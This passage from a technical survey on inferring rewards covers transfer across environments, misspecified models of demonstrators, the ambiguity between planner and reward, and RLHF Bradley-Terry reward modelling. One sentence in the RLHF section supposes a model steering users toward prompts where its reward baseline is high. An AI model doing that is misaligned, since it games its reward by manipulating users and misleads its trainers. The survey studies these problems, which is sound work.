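| 5% | 77.7% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

The log-policy reward is nearly right after a small change to the environment but completely wrong after a large change, so successful transfer to a similar environment is only weak evidence that a reward is correct.

### Environments that are too similar to learn from

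Similar environments make a reward easier to transfer but harder to learn. The rank condition for two demonstrators only requires that their environments leave no common ambiguity besides a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows that this isn't enough when estimates are imperfect.

In the counterexample, a good state has reward 1, a bad state has reward 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In the first environment, the next state is bad with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in the bad state raises it slightly. The rank condition holds for any nonzero increase, however small.

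Suppose the observer has the reward backwards and thinks that the good state earns −1. In the first environment, the demonstrator's choices make no difference, so it picks each action half the time under either reward. In the second, if the increase is 0.01, the demonstrator would take the unusual action in 49.8% of its visits to the bad state under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. By our calculation, the observer would need to see roughly 50,000 of these decisions for the difference to reach two standard errors.

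The mistake becomes obvious in the paper's third environment, where the agent has more control and can choose to stay in the good state or leave it. We calculate that an agent with the true reward stays 66% of the time, while one with the reversed reward stays 36%.

The paper replaces the yes-or-no rank test with an angle. In a problem with two states, each environment's shaping terms form a plane in the four-dimensional space of rewards. Both planes contain the constant rewards, so they always share a line. The second principal angle is the angle between the planes around this line, and the rank condition holds whenever it isn't zero. The angle also explains the trouble with similar discount factors, since it is 26.6° for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0 but only 0.46° for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.49.

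If θ is this angle for two environments, and both demonstrators are within ε̂ of optimal under the fitted reward, the loss from using that reward under any other transition probabilities is at most

ε̂ / (C sin²(θ/2)),

where C depends on the problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give an algorithm that needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε̂². Putting the two results together, halving a small angle multiplies the demonstrations this analysis requires by sixteen.

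The guarantee assumes that every policy visits each state with some minimum frequency, and its constants can be very large. For the softmax rule, 1/C contains the factor exp(2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward in the class. With R = 2.773 and λ = 1, this factor alone is 65,536 for γ = 0.5 and about 10²⁴ for γ = 0.9. These are worst-case bounds, so actual transfer may be much better. The bounds grow as the demonstrator becomes more consistent, because the information about its reward comes from its rare mistakes.

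In a grid world with two demonstrators, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind, the angle grew with the strength of the wind. The fitted reward also became more accurate and performed better under a south wind, as the theorem predicts.

### Moving an anchored reward

An anchor can resolve the ambiguity in the reward without a second demonstrator, but estimation error still carries over to the new environment. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study an observer who has expert data from a source environment and ordinary transition data from a target environment. The target may differ from the source in its transition probabilities, discount factor and temperature.

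The obvious method, called modular, estimates the anchored reward in the source environment and then solves the soft Bellman equation in the target. But the source estimate never satisfies its own Bellman equation exactly, and the remaining error carries over directly into the target's rewards. The coupled method solves both equations together. Near the solution, this introduces a correction that cancels the error's first-order effect, leaving only its square and higher powers. The correction can't remove errors in the estimated source transitions, and if the anchor is wrong, both methods approach the same wrong answer.

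Their guarantees bound the distance between the estimated and correct soft action values in the target environment, for the reward that the anchor selects. The squared error falls as 1/√n, where n is the size of each data set. The resulting bound on lost reward falls only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. The coupled guarantee needs source data on the states that the best target policy reaches. The bound is weak if that policy often reaches states the expert rarely visited.

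Hao and colleagues tested the methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions. In the target, they changed how patients respond to treatment, and they used "no treatment" as the anchor. The table shows results with 2,500 source episodes, 25,000 target episodes and a low target temperature. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy, and the other columns are mean squared errors. The coupled-offset method starts from the modular solution and learns a joint correction.

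| Method | Regret | Error in target soft values | Error in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 0.171 | 83.38 | 5.63 |
| Coupled | 0.168 | 6.74 | 4.76 |
| Coupled-offset | 0.168 | 6.42 | 18.62 |

Coupling greatly improved the estimated values, but regret fell by only about 2%. The coupled-offset method had more than three times the modular method's reward error but produced a slightly better policy. So even good performance in a new environment doesn't prove the reward is accurate.

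The large reward error came mostly from the anchor, which is the no-treatment action. Hao and colleagues calculate each reward by comparing an action against no treatment, so a poor estimate for no treatment affects every other reward. Under the expert's weighting, the two coupled methods had almost the same error in the values from which they calculate the reward, but their errors for no treatment alone were 489 and 122.

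### Imitation and transfer in experiments

Zeng and colleagues tested imitation and transfer on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. For the transfer test, they inferred a reward from one expert trajectory on a custom ant, then used that reward to train an ant with disabled legs. The imitation scores come from a separate test on the standard ant, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. f-IRL infers a state-only reward by matching how often the expert visits each state.

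| Method | Imitation score, standard ant | Transfer score, disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 4,363 | −1 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Not reported | 130 |
| f-IRL | 4,572 | 156 |
| Zeng and colleagues, state-only reward | 4,675 | 188 |
| Expert, or training on the true reward | 5,926 | 320 |

IQ-Learn's imitation score was 7% below that of Zeng and colleagues' state-only method, but its reward was useless for training the disabled ant. Training on even the best inferred reward gave only 59% of the score from training on the true reward.

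The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from the algorithm and how much from assuming that the reward depends only on the state. A version of Zeng and colleagues' method whose reward also depends on the action had the best imitation score on the standard ant, 4,984, but they left it out of the transfer test. Including it would have helped separate the two explanations.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) varied the environments more systematically. The observer first watches the demonstrator in every environment on a fixed list, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

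After an initial phase, the worst loss across the listed environments provably falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. The rate doesn't depend on how many environments are on the list. For an environment outside the list, any part of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals adds error that more demonstrations can't reduce. The theorem assumes that the features and temperature are known.

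The experiments used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 trajectories, either from a list of ten environments or from just one of them, then measured its worst loss across 1,000 new environments. In one kind of list, the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were much more distinctive than others. The table shows average losses, multiplied by 100.

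| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial phase | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned in one environment transferred worse than a direct copy of the demonstrator's policy. This contradicts the usual argument that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for rewards with an unresolved ambiguity. It probably happened because the learning method filled in the undetermined part of the reward arbitrarily, and the policy trained on that reward in a new environment then exploited the mistakes.

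The methods performed about equally well when all ten listed environments revealed the same information about the reward. A comparison using only such environments would not have shown the differences in the table.

Villin and colleagues also tried lists of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. Choosing mazes actively from the start needed 20 trajectories to reach the accuracy that visiting each maze in turn reached with 100. The active method often chose mazes in which the demonstrator couldn't reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

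## Wrong or unknown models of the demonstrator

The fifth premise is that the demonstrator chooses by the rule the observer assumes. For people this is almost certainly false. Behavioural economists have documented many systematic departures from rational choice, such as overvaluing near-term rewards, and Skalse and Abate don't expect anyone ever to have an error-free model of human behaviour. The practical question is therefore how much a wrong rule distorts the inferred reward.

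A perfect fit doesn't show that the rule is right. Suppose an observer of the two-state demonstrator correctly assumes that the reward depends only on the state, but may be wrong about the temperature λ, the discount factor γ, or the chance q that an action has the opposite of its usual effect. To explain the observed odds of 4 to 1, the observer needs a reward gap of

r(R) − r(L) = λ log 4 / (γ(1 − 2q)).

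| The observer's mistake | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| None | 2.773 |
| Assumes λ = 2 instead of 1 | 5.545 |
| Assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 1.540 |
| Thinks actions do the opposite 10% of the time | 3.466 |
| Thinks the two actions have each other's effects | −2.773 |

All five models reproduce the 80% exactly. In the last row, the observer has the demonstrator's preference backwards.

### What it means to tolerate a wrong model

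Skalse and Abate treat a decision rule as a function that turns a reward into a policy. The observer assumes the rule f, and the demonstrator follows the rule g. If the true reward is r, the observer sees the policy g(r) and, with unlimited data, finds some reward r̂ for which f(r̂) = g(r).

We also need a standard for when r̂ is close enough to r. A strict standard is that both rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a looser one is that they have the same best policies. Given a standard, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

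1. Whenever f(r̂) = g(r), the rewards r̂ and r are close enough.
2. The assumed rule f can produce every policy that g can produce.
3. If the demonstrator did follow f, the observer would find a reward that is close enough.
4. The two rules are different.

The third condition excludes flukes in which g happens to avoid exactly the rewards that f confuses.

When f meets the third condition, robustness is simpler to test. The model f is robust to a different rule g exactly when g(r) = f(t(r)), where t replaces each reward with one that is close enough. This means the demonstrator must act as the assumed model would with an equivalent reward. Skalse and Abate also prove that if the demonstrator's real behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous, no choice of f, right or wrong, can fix that.

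### A wrong temperature

Under the strict standard, the softmax model is robust only to a wrong temperature. Rewards that rank all policies the same way differ only by shaping, redistribution over next states and scale. Of these, only scale affects a softmax policy, and doubling every reward changes the policy in the same way as halving the temperature.

The temperature has to be the same in every state. If the demonstrator chooses more carefully in R than in L, an observer who assumes a single temperature will conclude that mistakes in R lose it more reward.

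A wrong temperature can still cause wrong predictions. Suppose the observer assumes λ = 2 and so infers a gap of 5.545. If the demonstrator then loses 1 unit of reward each time it stays put, the observer predicts that it will stay in R 68% of the time, but it actually stays 54% of the time. The prediction is too high because the observer has doubled the demonstrator's own reward but not the penalty. The inferred reward ranks policies correctly in the original problem, but its scale is wrong relative to anything measured from outside.

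Skalse and Abate consider an agent that chooses noisily now but values the future as if it would choose perfectly later. Under the looser standard, a model of this agent identifies the best policies correctly for any demonstrator that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest probability. For example, the demonstrator could pick at random 40% of the time and take the best action otherwise. The model of a perfect demonstrator is not robust to any error under either standard.

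### A wrong discount factor or transition model

Skalse and Abate's results for the other two parameters, the discount factor and the transition model, look much worse. They measure how different two rewards are by removing shaping and redistribution, rescaling both rewards to length 1, and halving the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, which is an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards. They prove the same for a wrong transition model. The only exception for discounting is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

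The theorem allows any reward that fits, but the formula above assumes a state-only reward. This explains their apparent conflict: in the formula, assuming γ = 0.49 instead of 0.5 changes the gap only from 2.773 to 2.829.

We can see what goes wrong by building a bad one. An observer who assumes γ = 0.49 can choose soft values of 200 for L and 0 for R, which gives these rewards:

| State and action | Fitted reward |
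|---|---|
| L, stay | 100.4 |
| L, switch to R | 199.8 |
| R, stay | −0.2 |
| R, switch to L | −99.6 |

With γ = 0.49, the shaping terms cancel and the model chooses R 80% of the time. With the true γ of 0.5, they don't quite cancel, leaving a bonus of 2 for each arrival in L. An agent with this reward and γ = 0.5 would go to L 65% of the time.

The guarantee still fails if we use the fitted reward only with γ = 0.49, because the true reward might itself contain a very large shaping term that cancels at 0.5 but not at 0.49. Any discount factor we use for the comparison differs from the observer's or from the demonstrator's.

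The theorem is correct, but the counterexample needs rewards about 70 times as large as the true one. The theorem is therefore less of a problem for an observer who has a reason to exclude such large rewards. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, and point out that the true reward and the fitted reward must both lie in the restricted set. A training method that tends to produce small rewards doesn't guarantee that the true reward is in that set.

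Their proof for wrong transitions relies on redistribution over next states, so it may not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action. Even then, large shaping terms can cause similar errors. An observer who wrongly thinks that *stay* fails 1% of the time can fit the two-state demonstrator perfectly with a reward under which the best plan is to remain in L.

They also prove that if a rule responds continuously to the reward, a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. For example, a demonstrator who chooses R over L 50.1% of the time seems to prefer R slightly, but at 49.9% seems to prefer L slightly. This matters little if the demonstrator has strong preferences. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size excludes the problem only if the minimum applies to what is left after removing any shaping term, since shaping could otherwise supply the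 size.

### When a small modelling error stays small

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) set the ambiguity aside by assuming that the correct model would identify a single vector of reward parameters, θ*, from the recorded behaviour. They study how far the parameters inferred with a wrong model are from θ*, and measure the modelling error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one.

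Their first result is that a small error in the assumed model of the demonstrator can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any record from an environment with continuous actions, and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator whose rule for choosing actions is as close to the assumed one as we like, for every state and every reward. Each recorded action was this demonstrator's single most likely choice, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest possible.

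Their example has one state and actions between 0 and 1. A parameter θ near 0 means the demonstrator likes actions near 0, and a θ near 1 means it likes actions near 1. The only recorded action is 1, so fitting the softmax model gives a θ near 1. But suppose the demonstrator's θ is near 0, and it has a quirk that multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around the recorded action. If the interval is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes the policy.

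This seems unlikely to happen by accident. Hong and colleagues design the quirk after seeing the record, and the interval's total probability is so small that the demonstrator would seldom choose an action in it again. A longer record would mostly contain actions that reveal the demonstrator's real taste. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible record, but it doesn't show that typical records are misleading.

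The second result gives a condition that prevents such errors. Hong and colleagues assume that the log-probability of every action is strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c > 0. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) × D,

where D is the average divergence between the demonstrator's policy and the assumed one under the true reward, in the states the demonstrator visits.

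With unlimited data, the proof is short. Let ℓ(θ) be the assumed model's average negative log-likelihood, and let θ̃ minimise it. Because of the curvature, ℓ(θ*) exceeds ℓ(θ̃) by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². Since ℓ(θ̃) is at least the entropy of the demonstrator's own choices, and ℓ(θ*) is exactly D above that entropy, (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖² is at most D. This proof requires curvature only of the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues also require it of the demonstrator's real rule.

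Suppose the two-state demonstrator discounts with γ = 0.4, but the observer assumes γ = 0.5 and a state-only reward. The demonstrator chooses R 75.2% of the time, so the observer infers a gap of 2.218 instead of 2.773, a squared error of 0.31. D is 0.0068 and the smallest curvature between the two estimates is 0.04, so the bound on the squared error is 0.34, close to the actual value.

Hong and colleagues also bound D itself when the demonstrator has a wrong idea of the transitions or discounts too heavily. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the mistake, but it can be very loose. Here it is 3.7, more than 500 times the actual divergence.

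The bound depends on c, the curvature of the likelihood. With a free table of rewards, the likelihood is flat along shaping directions, so c is zero and there is no bound. Skalse and Abate's counterexamples lie in those directions, so the two papers don't contradict each other. The curvature is also very small if the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. If it chose R 99.99% of the time, 2/c would be about 80,000, and a very small modelling error could come with a large error in the reward.

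Strong concavity can fail in ordinary problems too. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6, so a demonstrator who usually goes up could have a low θ or a high one.

### Experiments with biased demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested whether natural biases behave more like the adversarial construction or like the bound. They used three grid worlds with a goal worth an unknown θ > 1, a nearer waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps the agent. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance and others discounted future rewards too heavily, while the observer assumed they had neither bias.

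They also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, with the pad in three different positions. The observer had to infer the pad's position from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, the reward error rose less than proportionally with the policy divergence.

For a test with real people, they recorded ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then moved the assumed model in steps from a near-optimal policy to the imitation of the players, and the reward error shrank as the model improved. The error had to reach zero at the end, where the assumed model and the demonstrator were the same policy. The steps before that are more informative, because no small modelling error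 there produced a terrible reward.

These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown reward parameter, which limits how many rewards can be equivalent. The results are better evidence about biases in well-identified problems than about flexible reward models.

Small errors in the model of the demonstrator may be tolerable, but common errors are not small. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compares an observer who knows how a simulated person is irrational with one who always assumes the person is noisily rational. In random decision problems and a driving task, using the wrong model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one grid world, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of view. An observer who assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward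 can't be much worse.

According to Hong and colleagues, Chan and colleagues found that a person with a bias can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the observer models the bias correctly.

### Planners and rewards

So far the observer has had a roughly correct rule. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if the rule is completely unknown and the observer must infer it together with the reward.

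Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). The planner p is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and limitations. R is the person's reward, and their behaviour is p(R). They assume the observer knows everything about the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so more behavioural data can't help.

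This description assumes that people have a reward, and doubts about that would only make the observer's task harder. More importantly, a planner is a function defined for every possible reward, but the person has only one, so the observer sees a single output and has to guess the rest.

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner may ignore its input. The table lists five explanations of an agent who always heads for R in the two-state world.

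| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Gets as much long-run reward as possible | 1 in R, 0 in L |
| Gets as little long-run reward as possible | −1 in R, 0 in L |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for heading to R, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for heading to R, 0 otherwise |
| Heads for R whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. The second pair is the anti-rational counterpart of the first. It describes an agent that hates being in R and reliably does what is worst for itself.

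The softmax demonstrator's policy π also stays the same if we change the sign of every reward and of the temperature, because the soft values and soft action values change sign with them. So a reward of −2.773 in R with λ = −1 fits the 80% as well as the true pair does. Requiring λ to be positive already assumes that the demonstrator isn't trying to fail.

This step is mathematically trivial, but it has a serious consequence for anyone who wants to act on the person's behalf. Take the reward r whose best and worst policies differ most in value, and call the difference M. Any policy's shortfall from the best policy under r and its shortfall from the best under −r add up to M, because the best policy for one reward is the worst for the other. At least one shortfall is therefore M/2 or more, so an assistant that can't rule out either reward has no policy guaranteed to lose less than half the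 largest possible loss.

The ambiguity also appears in less artificial cases. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. The advertisement may have given them a new desire, which they planned well to satisfy, or it may have overridden their planning while their desires stayed the same. Both combinations of planning and desires fit everything they do.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

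Scientists routinely prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't favour the intended pair, even though "this person wants R and tries to get it" seems simpler than "this person hates R and always fails to avoid it".

They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Suppose the simplest pair that fits the policy has a program K bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more than K bits. A few more bits turn that program into one for a degenerate pair, made up of a planner that ignores its input and always outputs the policy, and a reward of zero. This degenerate pair is therefore among the simplest that fit. A similar construction works for the other two. The anti-rational twin is about as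 simple as the intended pair, because it only adds two minus signs.

Program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the intended pair is a built-in command and every other pair takes millions of bits. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the claim to reasonable languages, in which operations such as applying a planner, finding a maximum or changing a sign add at most c bits, for some small c. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but one that needed very many bits to change a sign would be a strange choice.

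Even a small c can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves a program's probability for each extra bit. If the two minus signs add ten bits, the intended pair is 1,024 times as probable as its twin. However, a language in which minimising is the basic operation could reverse these odds. Both pairs fit all the evidence equally well, so the evidence never corrects the initial choice of language. Simplicity might favour the intended pair in practice, but only because of that choice.

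Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, in a reasonable language, the intended pair can't be much simpler than the degenerate pairs. They conjecture that for humans it is considerably more complex. If the pairs were equally complex, a simplicity prior would leave the observer undecided, but if the intended pair were thousands of bits more complex, the prior would strongly favour a wrong answer.

They support the conjecture by arguing that the intended pair must contain information that the policy doesn't, including which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that participants disagreed about the rational choice in a famous puzzle about gambles, and some changed their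 minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating desires from errors.

This evidence shows that people's judgements about rationality are complicated, which suggests but doesn't establish that the person's real planner and reward are too. The conjecture is probably false for some agents. For example, the shortest description of a chess program's moves may well be its search method together with its scoring rule. Even then, the degenerate pairs are as simple as the real pair, because one can put the whole program inside a planner that ignores the reward it is given.

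Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we also count running time, the planner that ignores its input still does well, since it takes no longer than the policy itself. If we require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, none of the three degenerate pairs qualifies, but we could use one pair in some states and another in the rest, and adjust the split until the complexities balance.

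### From "not favoured" to "not inferable"

The argument shows that complete knowledge of behaviour and a general preference for simplicity aren't enough to determine what someone wants, but it doesn't show that finding out is impossible. People judge each other's preferences every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share further "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. These assumptions can't come from observed behaviour alone.

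An observer can therefore respond by assuming more about the planner or by collecting something other than ordinary behaviour.

### Assuming more about the planner

The softmax rule is a normative assumption. It adds no data and assumes that people are more likely to do what is better for them. Economists make a similar assumption when they infer preferences from choices. The assumption is often acceptable, but as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

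A more flexible approach allows for particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer a person's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning or hyperbolic discounting. This can explain repeated mistakes that would distort the inferred preferences if all errors were assumed to be random. The observer must still assume that the permitted biases include the right ones. Permitting more biases makes this more likely, but it also allows more explanations of the same behaviour.

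### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Mistaken beliefs are a particularly common reason people choose badly. Rawat and Rust explain in their August 2026 survey that both econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will do. In the usual model, the transition probabilities p(s′|s,a) represent both what happens and what the demonstrator thinks will happen. An observer who estimates them from recorded transitions and uses them for both assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct.

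Dropping this assumption adds many unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, a full set of beliefs contains |S||A|(|S| − 1) independent numbers. In the two-state example that is four, while the policy provides only two numbers in total.

A single unknown belief is enough to make the reward unidentifiable. Let q now be the demonstrator's own estimate of the chance that an action does the opposite of what it should. If the reward depends only on the state, behaviour determines the product (1 − 2q)(r(R) − r(L)) but not its two factors. A demonstrator who understands the world and values R 2.773 more than L chooses the action that leads to R 80% of the time. So does one who thinks that actions go wrong a quarter of the time and values R 5.545 more than L. So does a third who values L 2.773 more than R but has the two actions mixed up.

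The third explanation becomes less believable as the record gets longer, because someone who wants to be in L and keeps landing in R should eventually notice. But this assumes that the demonstrator learns from experience, and Hong and colleagues cite evidence that people persistently misjudge inertia and overestimate their control over chance events. They also describe work by Reddy and colleagues in which learning a person's mistaken model of the world improved the inferred reward. The two-state example shows that such improvements need an additional restriction or source of data.

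### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

Such data could come from tasks whose reward the observer already knows. The observer can study how people plan in those tasks, then use the resulting model of their planning to infer rewards in other tasks.

Suppose we give the two-state demonstrator 1 unit of reward for each step it spends in L, on top of its unknown reward. Explanations that previously made the same predictions would then make different ones.

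| Explanation of the original 80% | Chooses R after the payment |
|---|---|
| Correct beliefs, prefers R by 2.773 | 70.8% |
| Thinks actions go wrong 25% of the time, prefers R by 5.545 | 75.7% |
| Has the actions mixed up, prefers L by 2.773 | 86.8% |
| Anti-rational (λ = −1), prefers L by 2.773 | 86.8% |

An observer who sees the demonstrator choose R 70.8% of the time can reject the other three explanations, but only by assuming that the demonstrator values the payment at +1 and that the payment doesn't change how it plans. An anti-rational demonstrator that valued the payment at −1 would also choose R 70.8% of the time. The experiment therefore also relies on a modest normative assumption, that people like being paid.

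In larger problems the planner may be hard to learn even with such data. Shah and colleagues studied this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019). According to Hong and colleagues, the study concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann say the problem can be made manageable by training the planner on examples with known rewards, or by starting from a noisily rational planner and letting it adapt. Even a well-trained planner carries over to new tasks only if people have the same biases there. For example, someone who plans well in a short laboratory game may plan badly for retirement.

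### Looking inside the demonstrator

The observer might also examine how the demonstrator reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he had them. Alice calls, and two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain why. She may want to win the money and have judged from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

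If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version of the program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. The code would show which calculation led to the call, which we can't learn from her action alone.

This assumes that the parts of the program mean what we think they mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else. The problem is harder if Alice is human, because a brain has no labelled variables, and deciding which patterns of activity represent desires and which represent beliefs again requires assumptions about how people think. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's cards, which would separate these two explanations. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that we already rely on many normative assumptions whenever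 we interpret another person's behaviour.

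## Human comparisons and language models as evidence of rewards

Developers of language models usually show people, called evaluators, two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They fit a reward to these choices and then train the model to produce answers with high reward, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They seldom infer a reward by watching someone act over many steps. A choice between two answers is also behaviour, but it leads to no later steps, so the observer does not have to separate the reward from future value.

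### The Bradley–Terry model

Let r(x,y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. The standard model, which goes back to Bradley and Terry, assumes that an evaluator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the softmax rule with two actions, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0. Training maximises the sum of log σ(r(x,winner) − r(x,loser)) over all recorded comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset in which two models were asked who the South African president was. One answered Jacob Zuma, the other answered Cyril Ramaphosa, and the evaluator preferred the second answer. The likelihood of this record rises as the reward for the second answer increases relative to the reward for the first.

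If evaluators prefer y₁ to y₂ 80% of the time, the reward gap between them is log 4 ≈ 1.386. In the two-state example, the same 80% was consistent with very different preferences between the states. Here the log-policy reward, log 0.8 for y₁ and log 0.2 for y₂, has the correct gap.

Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding any function b(x) of the prompt to the reward doesn't change these differences, because both answers receive the same amount. For a prompt with n answers, unlimited comparisons therefore determine n − 1 independent differences, but not the constant that can be added to all n rewards.

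### When the likelihood has a finite maximum

Comparisons can determine all the reward gaps only if they link the answers together. If the answers to a prompt fall into two groups and nobody compares one group with the other, the likelihood doesn't depend on the gap between the groups. Nobody compares answers to different prompts either, which is why any b(x) can be added to the reward.

A finite record of comparisons has to meet a stricter condition: however we split a prompt's answers into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. If one group had won every comparison with the other, we could keep raising all its rewards by the same amount. This would make those wins more probable and leave all other comparisons unchanged, so no finite rewards would maximise the likelihood.

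Suppose answer A beat B in three of four comparisons, and B beat C in all five. The estimated reward gap between A and B is log 3 ≈ 1.099, but C's estimated reward falls without limit as training continues. A single win for C over A or B would make the maximum-likelihood estimate finite.

Real datasets rarely repeat a comparison often enough to meet this condition separately for each prompt, so reward models share parameters across prompts. Liu and colleagues describe a reward that is a weighted sum of language model features, which turns training into logistic regression on feature differences. A model such as LLaMA 7B supplies 4,096 features. If the feature differences in 4,000 comparisons are linearly independent, some set of weights ranks every winner above its loser, and scaling up those weights always raises the likelihood. The size of the fitted rewards then depends on a penalty or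 on when training stops, as it did for demonstrators who never make mistakes.

### What the missing function of the prompt affects

RLHF usually trains a model to maximise the reward minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, which discourages large changes. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)/Z(x),

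where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding b(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the best policy for each prompt stays the same.

The missing function b(x) matters for any decision that compares rewards across prompts. Suppose one prompt has two excellent answers and another has two harmful ones, and evaluators prefer the first answer 80% of the time in both cases. A reward model that assigns 5 and 3.614 to the answers in each pair fits these preferences perfectly. If a developer releases only answers whose reward exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 4, the better of the two harmful answers will pass. Average rewards on two different sets of prompts are also not comparable, but improvements are, because the difference in reward between a first and a second draft for the same prompt doesn't depend on b(x).

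In a long conversation, if an answer influences what the user asks next, a model rewarded with r(x,y) at every turn could steer the user towards prompts where b(x) happens to be high.

### Unknown noise

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. If evaluators find some answers harder to judge, or disagree about them more, the model can only shrink the gap in reward. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model in which the perceived quality of an answer is a draw from a normal distribution with mean r(x,y) and standard deviation s(x,y). The first answer then wins with probability

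Φ((r₁ − r₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An 80% preference fits a gap of 1.19 with both standard deviations equal to 1, but also a gap of 11.9 with both equal to 10. Fang and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities don't change if we add a constant to every mean, or multiply all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Because a comparison never involves two prompts, we can even use a different constant and a different multiplier for each prompt.

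Their remedy uses two more labels for each answer, which record whether its perceived quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the values of Φ⁻¹ for the two pass rates, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an answer passes the first threshold 84% of the time and the second 31% of the time. Then z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −0.5, so s is 1.33 and r is 0.33. Since the thresholds are the same for every prompt, the labels also determine b(x).

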